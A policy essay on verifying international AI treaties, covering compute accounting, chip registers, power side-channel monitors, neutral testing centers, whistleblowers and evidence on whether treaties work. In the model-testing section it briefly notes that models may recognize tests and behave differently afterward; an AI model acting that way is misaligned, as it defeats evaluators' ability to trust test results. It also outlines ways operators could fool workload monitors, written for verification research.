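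In compute accounting, an inspector works out how many operations a data center's chips performed and checks whether the operator's declared work explains them all. For example, a site might have 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they might average 40% of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 10^24 in 30 days. The 2025 draft treaty would prohibit training above that level. If the declared work accounts for only half of those operations, the inspector has to find out what the other half were for.

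Small measurement errors matter more at large sites. A data center with 100,000 of these chips performs about 10^26 operations in a month. An operator who hid 1% of that work could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, and inspectors would miss it unless their measurements were accurate to within 1%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore covers only rules on large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of chips running for several months.

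Better training methods also weaken a threshold. Suppose researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The 1,000 chips could then train that model in 15 days instead of 30, or 500 chips could train it in 30. A threshold of 10^24 would allow a model that once needed 2 × 10^24. To keep the same limit on ability, the parties would have to cut the threshold to 5 × 10^23, and inspectors would have to look for projects half as large.

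Efficiency may improve much faster than the threefold gain each year that Scher and colleagues estimated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to 60-fold. At that rate, 17 chips could do after a year what takes 1,000 today, and the draft treaty would leave almost that many, 16 H100s, unmonitored.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that operators describe their work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centers do no other work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching it on three of the checks and a 20% chance on the fourth, their overall chance of catching it would be about 20%.

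Records of chip sales are a good place to start looking for hidden data centers, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every registered chip. If a country had registered a million chips and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

Sampling can't find chips that were never on the register. Companies sold millions of chips before any such register existed, and smuggled chips may have no formal records. Governments that expect a treaty might also stockpile chips before it takes effect. Barnett thinks new production would be considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

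Satellite images, electricity use and news reports can already reveal the largest data centers. A site with 100,000 H100s needs roughly 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, while one with 1,000 needs about 1.5 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. A government might also hide a large site underground or underwater, but it would need specialist contractors, whose employees could reveal the site.

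Harack and colleagues assume that companies will learn to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small data centers too. The parties could cover some of them by lowering the number of chips at which an owner must make a declaration, but this would also bring many more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

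When inspectors know where a data center is, they can count its chips, compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, and install tamper-evident cameras. The IAEA already does similar work at nuclear sites, so these inspections need permission more than new technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. As Scher notes, no member has yet requested one.

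Military sites are the hardest to verify. A government may keep AI chips beside secret weapons or intelligence systems and refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Even if it has no forbidden project there, it can't prove this to a rival without letting someone look. Harack and colleagues recommend that governments start keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment now, so that they could accept inspections later.

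### Seeing what the chips do

An inspector can count a company's chips but can't tell by looking whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors need some way to check what the chips are computing without copying the company's models or its customers' data.

One way to verify compliance is to use security features inside the chips. Some advanced chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot project for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. In a verification system, each chip would produce a signed record of the code and data it had used.

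These features probably aren't secure enough yet to stop a determined government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the hardware security of leading companies several times. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making a chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing data centers. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure the power the chips use. Inspectors could also repeat random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get roughly the same result. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, whereas new features inside chips would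 take several years to spread. Precise measurements might require a device for every chip, or millions of devices. One device per rack of chips would be cheaper but less accurate.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training a model from running a finished one, and both from other work, with 97% accuracy. They also tried to disguise training. An improved version of the software caught nearly all of these attempts, except one type that it often missed until they added another check.

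Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, gave a monitor recordings of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds. But an operator who corrupted the original recordings could make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors could expose some of these failures by running training themselves and checking that the monitor flagged it.

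Both experiments used a single chip, and monitoring a whole data center may be much harder. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. Researchers have yet to test this.

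A meter on the whole building would be simpler. Training repeats the same steps, which gives the power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) examines whether inspectors could detect undeclared training this way, and notes that the electrical system between the chips and the meter can filter the rhythm out.

Larger trials have begun, according to the companies running them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that reruns declared work on a rack of H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100s, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its results, including the failures. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

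Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but that governments could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed conditions that favor a cheater, such as rapid algorithmic progress. The later experiments support their view that sensors outside a chip can detect training. But those experiments used only a few racks of chips, far less than the investment Harack and colleagues had in mind, so there is little reason to think that the five years of serious effort have begun.

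Barnett suggests that in an emergency, governments could switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would be much easier to check than whether running chips are being used only in permitted ways, but nobody could use the chips in the meantime.

### Testing models without stealing them

A government that wants proof of a safety test must know that the model the company tested is the same one the company is using. Harack and colleagues propose checking this with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file's contents, but changing the file would change the string.

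While a company runs a model, its data center would produce a commitment, which is a string calculated from the model. The company would later take the model to a neutral data center that both governments had helped to build and guard. Computers there would recalculate the string and check it against the original. If the strings matched, the center would run the other government's secret tests on the model and release only the results, so that the company wouldn't see the tests and the other government wouldn't get the model.

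The neutral data center is still a proposal, but outside evaluators already test models with companies' cooperation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) examines how to make outside assessments of leading companies' safety and security more rigorous.

Even a perfect neutral center could confirm only that a company had complied with a testing duty and that its model had passed, not that the model was safe. Scher points out that researchers lack reliable tests for models that can recognize when they are being tested. Such a model might behave well during the test and differently afterward. Testers also can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because someone may later find a better way to use it.

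If a model failed, the agreement might require the company to delete it, and nobody knows how to verify that. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Barnett argues that a government might be unable to prove that it had destroyed every copy of a model, even if it had. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the difficulty of proving deletion is one of the better arguments for the prohibition the institute wants.

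### What people know

Whistleblowers and interviews require no new technology, and they can reveal almost any kind of violation. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with work on Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. In a project with 20 people, it would be 18%. A government would also choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. As AI does more of the work, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

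Rewards could encourage more people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies can also look for secret projects in other countries without those countries' permission. However, they may not want to reveal how they found one, which would make it hard to convince other governments.

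Employees are especially important for checking a research ban. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher lists 28 methods. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for supervising organizations that declare themselves, five for checking what known chips do, and three for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

An AI company could keep offering its existing models under such a ban, but inspectors would want to confirm that it wasn't developing better ones. AI tools could screen its code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could work at the company full-time, as regulators have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers might have to register their plans and get papers approved before publishing them. The more intrusive options include monitoring software on work computers, secure rooms where phones aren't allowed, lie detectors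 and sting operations.

A small secret laboratory that discovers a new training technique may not have enough chips to train a large model with it, and would then have to rent a larger data center. One promising way to detect this is for inspectors to review the code for every large training run at monitored sites and look for techniques that were unknown when the ban began. This method would fail if the laboratory had enough chips of its own.

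Most people who lost privacy would have done nothing wrong. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI. Suppose inspectors interviewed 20,000 of them, 10 of whom were secretly breaking the ban. If the interviews exposed 80% of the violators and wrongly cast suspicion on 1% of everyone else, inspectors would suspect eight violators and about 200 innocent people. Scher warns that governments could also use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He recommends letting software do the first review, so inspectors see only what it flags. Whistleblower programs intrude much less.

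Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Many useful experiments need only a few chips, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. For now, a secret project also needs experts, and other people might notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, the project will need only chips.

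### How soon inspectors must know

Inspectors also have to detect a violation early enough for other countries to respond. The IAEA's standard for this starts with a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA then estimates the conversion time, or how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon.

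The IAEA estimates that conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It assumes that the country has already built the facilities and prepared everything else. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, so inspectors need to check plutonium metal much more often than low-enriched uranium.

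For AI, a significant quantity could be the amount of unexplained compute that might produce a prohibited model. The conversion time would be how long a given number of chips needs to do that much computation. The table uses the same chips as before and compares the draft treaty's limit with the 10^27 FLOP cap that Aguirre suggested.

| Chips used in secret | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
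|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 30 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Under the lower limit, a monthly inspection of a large data center would be almost useless, because the operator could finish a forbidden run in a few hours. Inspectors would need devices that monitored the chips continuously. Under the higher limit, they could visit a site with 100,000 chips every few months and ignore a hidden cluster of 1,000. The higher limit is much easier to verify, but it allows far more capable models. Better training methods would shorten all these times unless the parties adjusted the limits.

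The IAEA also checks whether a country is diverting nuclear material a little at a time. An AI developer could similarly train a model in secret for a short time each day, resuming where it had stopped. Inspectors would therefore have to add up small discrepancies over months, as well as watch for a single large one.

Violations have to be detected sooner after the forbidden step with AI than with nuclear weapons. A country that has made the metal parts for a bomb still has to assemble it, whereas a company can copy an AI system and start using it as soon as training ends. If the system itself is the danger, inspectors have to find the project before training ends. There is more time for detection if other countries mainly fear losing their lead, initially up to a year in Gan's model.

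### From easiest to hardest

The table ranks six duties by how well inspectors could check them in December 2026.

| Duty | What inspectors could confirm now | What could improve its position |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and large training runs | Much of it, using company records, victims and whistleblowers | Exercises with staged incidents, to see whether companies report them |
| Test models before release | That a cooperative company carried out a test | A neutral data center that tests an American and a Chinese model without leaking either; tests that work on models that recognize them |
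| Keep training below a high cap, such as 10^27 FLOP | Where most of the largest data centers are, but not everything they compute | A trial lasting months in a working data center with thousands of chips, while experts try to cheat |
| Keep training below a low cap, such as 10^24 FLOP | Very little at small or hidden sites | An exercise in which one government hides 1,000 chips and another finds them |
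| Stop frontier research | Only what whistleblowers, interviews or spies reveal | A reliable way to find very small clusters; code screening that outside experts fail to fool |
| Delete a trained model | That the company deleted the copies it disclosed | No known method |

Some demonstrations would make verification look harder. If a company trained a frontier model across hundreds of small sites at little extra cost, a high cap would become nearly as hard to check as a low one. If AI systems made major discoveries on a handful of chips without human help, a secret research project would need far fewer people, and inspectors would lose most of those who might reveal it.

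American and Chinese researchers are already discussing verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that it could allow the two countries to cooperate on more of the risks that cross borders. A first experiment could follow a Cold War precedent, which Amodo also mentions. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods for checking limits on such tests. For AI, each government could let the other's engineers install jointly designed sensors in one ordinary commercial data center, and local experts could then try to hide training from the sensors. If the sensors missed it, the two governments would find out before either relied on them for its security.

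## Do treaties change what states do?

States keep most of the treaties they join, but this is weak evidence that treaties work, because governments prefer treaties that require little beyond what they were already willing to do. The broadest review of the evidence finds clear effects only for trade and finance treaties. Some arms control and environmental treaties also appear to have succeeded, though none of them restricted a technology as profitable as AI. These apparent successes came mostly where states benefited from joining or faced penalties for breaking the rules.

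### Why high compliance can mislead

The companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had already largely fulfilled this promise by publishing theirs in 2023. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, and the promise probably influenced them. Counting all five frameworks as results of the Seoul commitments would therefore overstate the commitments' effect.

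States that join an agreement often already differ from those that don't, and this selection effect can be mistaken for a result of the agreement. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) uses a rule of the International Monetary Fund to examine whether states comply because they made a legal commitment or because of the conditions that led them to make it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agree that the problem is real but argue that a treaty can both attract willing states and hold them to their commitments.

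Some scholars had concluded from good compliance records that treaties need little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or staff, or social and economic changes that governments can't control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answer with an analogy to school orchestras. An official finds that orchestras that rarely rehearse make no more mistakes than those that rehearse often and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rarely rehearse may be playing easier music.

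Downs and his coauthors measure a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% can last if the punishment for cheating is a return to the old tariffs for two rounds. With deeper cuts, a country gains more by cheating, so the punishment has to last longer. Beyond a cut of about 37%, even ending the treaty permanently isn't enough to deter cheating.

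Many arms treaties were shallow by this measure. The SALT II agreement of 1979 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%, close to what both had planned. The START treaty of 1991 is a better counterexample, because it cut the two countries' long-range missiles and bombers by about 30% and their warheads by 40%, without penalties for violations. However, the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so Downs and colleagues doubt that its earlier plans are a fair guide to what it would have done without the treaty.

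A duty to report AI incidents is shallow, while a cap of 10^24 FLOP is very deep for a country whose companies train frontier models. Even almost perfect compliance with the reporting duty would give little reason to expect governments to obey the cap. Most countries have no frontier developer and could accept the cap with almost no change in what they do. Their ratifications could later keep developers from moving there, but wouldn't restrain anyone training large models now.

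### What 224 studies found

In 2022, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the first systematic review of treaties' effects across many fields. Steven Hoffman, who led the review, writes for Democracy Without Borders that his team examined 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured those effects.

The team included only treaties among more than two countries. It sorted the results into six fields and converted each into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty of the estimate. This makes it possible to combine a study of child labor with a study of fish catches.

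In their policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties have consistently achieved their aims. They found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including an association with more child labor. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. Some countries may also have started counting working children more carefully after joining.

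The team then compared four ways of holding states to treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, for oversight and for transparency, and enforcement such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each additional government asked for weaker terms. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force.

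These findings are a warning against weak AI treaties, but they don't show that treaties outside trade are useless. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties either failed or lacked enough rigorous studies to show success. A Z-statistic also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If one treaty saves 1,000 lives, give or take 500, and another saves 100,000, give or take 50,000, both have a Z-statistic of 2. The review covers only treaties with more than two parties, so it excludes START and the other bilateral agreements that a US-China deal on AI would most resemble.

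The finding on enforcement has its own selection problem. Governments may accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. They may also add penalties where they expect cheating, which would make penalties look less effective than they are. The review can't separate these possibilities because governments don't assign penalties to treaties at random.

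*Estimating Dyadic Treatment Effects with Unknown Confounders* (2024), a study of free trade agreements among 37 countries and regions, found signs that agreements increased trade least between the countries most likely to sign them. If the same pattern held for AI, a treaty would have the most effect on the governments least likely to sign it.

Public health researchers disagree about how much enforcement matters. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, an article about the agreement World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025, argues that several mechanisms have secured compliance even with soft law. But it notes that countries can easily manipulate reports on their own readiness for epidemics, and recommends combining them with independent review. AI companies' assessments of their own models present a similar problem.

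### Four treaties compared

Individual treaties show how rules, inspections and rewards work together, though they can't provide the statistical evidence that the review lacked. The four in the table all restrict something dangerous that has peaceful or commercial uses, or is closely related to something that does.

| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) |
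|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the duty | High: cut listed chemicals by fixed dates | High for bombs, lower for civilian work that brings a country close to one | High: destroy stocks and declare work with listed chemicals | Lower: permits agents for peaceful purposes but sets no quantities |
| Cost of complying | Moderate, and lower once substitutes were available | Low for most members, high for those that wanted a bomb | High for destroying large stocks, low in lost military power | Low for states that had already given up the weapons |
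| Verification | Reports on production and trade; measurements of the air | IAEA inspections, called safeguards | Inspections of military and industrial sites | None |
| Enforcement | Restrictions on trade with non-members | Referral to the UN Security Council; other states' sanctions or attacks | Loss of membership rights; referral to the UN; limits on trade with non-members | Complaint to the Security Council |
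| Benefits for joiners | Money and later deadlines for developing countries | Access to civilian nuclear technology | Trade in listed chemicals; help against chemical attacks | Scientific exchange, with little money behind it |

### Trade and money in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. Developing countries received ten extra years to make their cuts, and in 1991 a fund began paying the added cost. China joined that year and India the next, after both had pressed for financial help. By 2009, every UN member had ratified the protocol.

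Downs and colleagues were skeptical, citing economists who believed that the protocol mostly wrote down cuts companies were ready to make anyway, and noting that most cuts came before ratification. But companies that expected the rules had good reason to act early, and the larger effects that Poirier and Hoffman report around signing fit this explanation. The skeptics were also writing in the 1990s, before developing countries had to make most of their cuts. It is harder to argue that those countries would have acted as soon without the fund and the trade restrictions.

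Scientists can also detect cheating on the CFC ban by measuring the atmosphere, but a secret AI training run leaves no similar trace in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

AI companies would lose much more from strict limits than CFC producers did. CFCs brought in only about 2% of sales at DuPont, the largest producer, which could also sell the substitutes. Frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. If superintelligence were banned, they would have no substitute of similar value to sell, though a requirement to test models would leave most of their business intact.

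The protocol's members considered restricting trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided this wasn't feasible. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would face the same difficulty. Advanced chips are more like the CFCs themselves, since they are physical goods from a few suppliers. Restricting their sale to non-members could work if the supplying countries joined. Payments might attract countries that want computing power or cheap access to models, but they would hardly sway the United States or China.

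### The nuclear treaty and Iran

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them today. South Africa also built a few but later dismantled them. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea withdrew three years before its first test in 2006, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

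Countries with no interest in nuclear weapons lose little by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a simple comparison of members and non-members has a severe selection problem. In 2016, political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then comparing members with very similar non-members. They estimated that the yearly chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

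CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. Of 13 earlier studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The comparison could still mislead, because governments that want a bomb try to hide it, so researchers can't correct for that ambition. But the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

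Nuclear safeguards improved after a serious failure. The IAEA had been checking the material that Iraq declared, but in 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found a secret program that might have been less than a year from a nuclear test. The agency then began looking for undeclared material as well, and more than 130 countries have since accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centers could miss unregistered ones in the same way.

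In Iran's case, inspectors found a problem and governments disagreed about the response. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. In September 2026, 23 of the board's 35 members voted to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such report in 20 years. Stephanie Liechtenstein of the Associated Press considers sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them (*UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

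By November 2026, inspectors had gone 17 months without access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Before the bombing, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, which the IAEA would normally check every month. Iran says it can't discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack. On November 12, Iran's Assembly of Experts, a powerful clerical body, asked the authorities to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026).

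The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon, but it also left inspectors knowing less about the uranium. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, which permits attacks on forbidden data centers as a last resort, carries the same risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that critics of an IAEA for AI often point to the original agency's trouble with enforcement. Enforcement would be even harder against the leading AI states, since the United States and China both have vetoes in the UN Security Council.

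The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for restraining followers than for restraining leaders. It let five states keep their weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union pressed their allies to go without. Washington and Beijing might be able to restrain other countries' AI projects in a similar way. But an AI limit would work only if they also restrained themselves, and the treaty restrains its leading members mainly through a promise to negotiate disarmament. Countries that gave up bombs could also get nuclear power under the treaty. A similar trade may be harder to arrange for AI, because a frontier model may be both the valuable product and the danger.

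### Chemical weapons, biological weapons and inspection

The conventions on chemical and biological weapons each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical one has inspectors, which makes them useful to compare. Such comparisons are rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists only two major arms control agreements outside the nuclear field since the Second World War that require verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has since collapsed.

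Members of the chemical convention declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stocks, in the United States, in July 2023. Destroying the weapons was expensive and took 26 years, so members clearly had to do more than sign the convention. But armies had come to think chemical weapons had limited value, and in 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile. The convention probably did more to make destruction complete and visible than to start it.

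Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, but inspectors failed to prevent it from cheating. The convention's investigators later concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. In 2021, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the convention's organization, which was a small penalty for a government fighting for survival.

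*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) says that the power to conduct short-notice "challenge" inspections has played a crucial role in making the Chemical Weapons Convention effective. No member has used that power, so it can only have worked as a deterrent, and nobody can observe any violations it prevented. The convention's routine inspections of private chemical plants are a more practical precedent for AI, because they show that foreign inspectors can visit companies under rules that protect trade secrets. However, AI inspectors would often need more sensitive information, and a leaked model is easier to copy than a chemical plant.

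The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, ratified it in 1975, and secretly expanded its own program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organization that presented itself as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The treaty gave other members no right to inspect the site, and they could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

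The Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, but it continued for well over a decade before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Relying on whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project could therefore fail for years in a police state, even if the project was large.

The United States complied with the Biological Weapons Convention because it had already renounced such weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. The Soviet Union also joined, but membership had little visible effect on its program. Inspections might have made cheating harder, but a laboratory that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly because it feared that inspections would expose commercial and defense secrets and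 doubted that they would catch cheaters. Governments would probably raise the same objections to inspections of AI research, where forbidden projects may also look like permitted ones.

### Which design features have the best support

Penalties have the best statistical support, though it is moderate at most. Trade law also fits the prediction that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block retaliation. As governments accepted deeper commitments, they gave the new World Trade Organization a rule that authorizes retaliation unless every member objects. Such a rule would suit AI better than a vote in the Security Council, because the accused state couldn't block the penalty by itself. But a powerful state can still disable the system. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few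 remained to hear cases. Losing governments could then stall rulings by appealing.

The ozone and nuclear treaties are evidence for offering benefits to countries that join, but this approach has had no comparable statistical test because payments weren't among the four mechanisms Hoffman's team compared. Such benefits seem most useful for bringing in countries that aren't developing frontier AI.

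Inspections probably help only when governments act on what inspectors find. That would explain why sources seem to disagree about verification, with *Governing dual-use technologies* calling it essential and Hoffman's team finding no benefit from oversight or transparency. Japan repeatedly broke the limits that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set on the size of warships. One historian whom Downs and colleagues cite argues that the United States missed most of the violations and that domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about. Likewise, in the two-state example of an AI race, inspections deter cheating only because the other state would start racing again.

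The case for negotiating in small groups is weaker, because Poirier and Hoffman call the link between group size and results only suggestive. *Governing dual-use technologies* says that bilateral agreements can avoid gridlock but may break down after events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Clear duties help inspectors and courts, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of clear duties.

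This evidence supports enforceable safety duties more than it supports a ban on superintelligence. Safety duties would require companies to give up less, so modest penalties might be enough. A ban would have to overcome far greater commercial and military temptation than any of the four treaties did. It might still work, because leaders who believed that superintelligence could kill them would have a stronger reason to comply than they had with CFCs.

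Governments could make an AI treaty's effect easier to measure by collecting data before it opens for signature. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compared cigarette consumption before and after countries adopted the tobacco treaty in 2003, and found that it did not fall faster worldwide afterward. Researchers could record which AI developers test their models before using them internally and how quickly they report break-ins, both in countries that later join and in those that don't. If the treaty worked, the largest changes should appear among developers that had neither run such tests nor reported break-ins before their governments joined.

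## Can rules be agreed in time and stay correct as AI changes?

Governments have sometimes agreed on narrow duties within months, usually just after an accident. They have taken much longer to agree on limits to technologies that major powers want. States would also need a way to update an AI agreement after signing it, because a compute threshold that suits today's models could be far too high in a few years.

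### Slow and fast negotiations

In November 2013, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They were still discussing them nine years later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on November 21, 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The accord may not be legally binding, and if they meet that date, it will have taken 15 years.

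About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026)). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The larger problem was that the convention's 128 members act by consensus, so any one of them can block the rest.

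States that want stricter rules can negotiate them outside a forum that requires consensus. In October 1996, after members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed only to restrict landmines, Canada invited other governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention. They signed it 14 months later, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar group could write an AI treaty quickly, but without the United States and China it would not cover most frontier developers.

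The ozone agreements are the usual example of states agreeing on rules quickly. States adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, in March 1985. They adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts, in September 1987, after only nine months of formal talks on the protocol. However, scientists had first warned about CFCs in 1974, and talks on the convention had begun in 1982.

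A nuclear accident produced an even faster agreement. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union at first told its neighbors nothing. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires early notification of accidents whose radiation could cross borders, and it took effect that October. Both superpowers signed, giving up very little, since the convention doesn't oblige them to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A duty to report AI break-ins is much more like this convention than like a limit on weapons.

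### The Red Lines deadline

In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for, and to back these limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

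The organizers' own timetable was more modest than their demand, because even if every step had succeeded, treaty negotiations would only have been starting at the end of 2026. They hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in Delhi in February 2026 and define them further in Geneva in July. By December, a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers would open the way to the negotiations.

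At the Delhi summit, 91 countries endorsed a non-binding declaration, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the summit created no means of enforcement. CeSIA titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"). The Geneva meeting produced pledges but no red lines.

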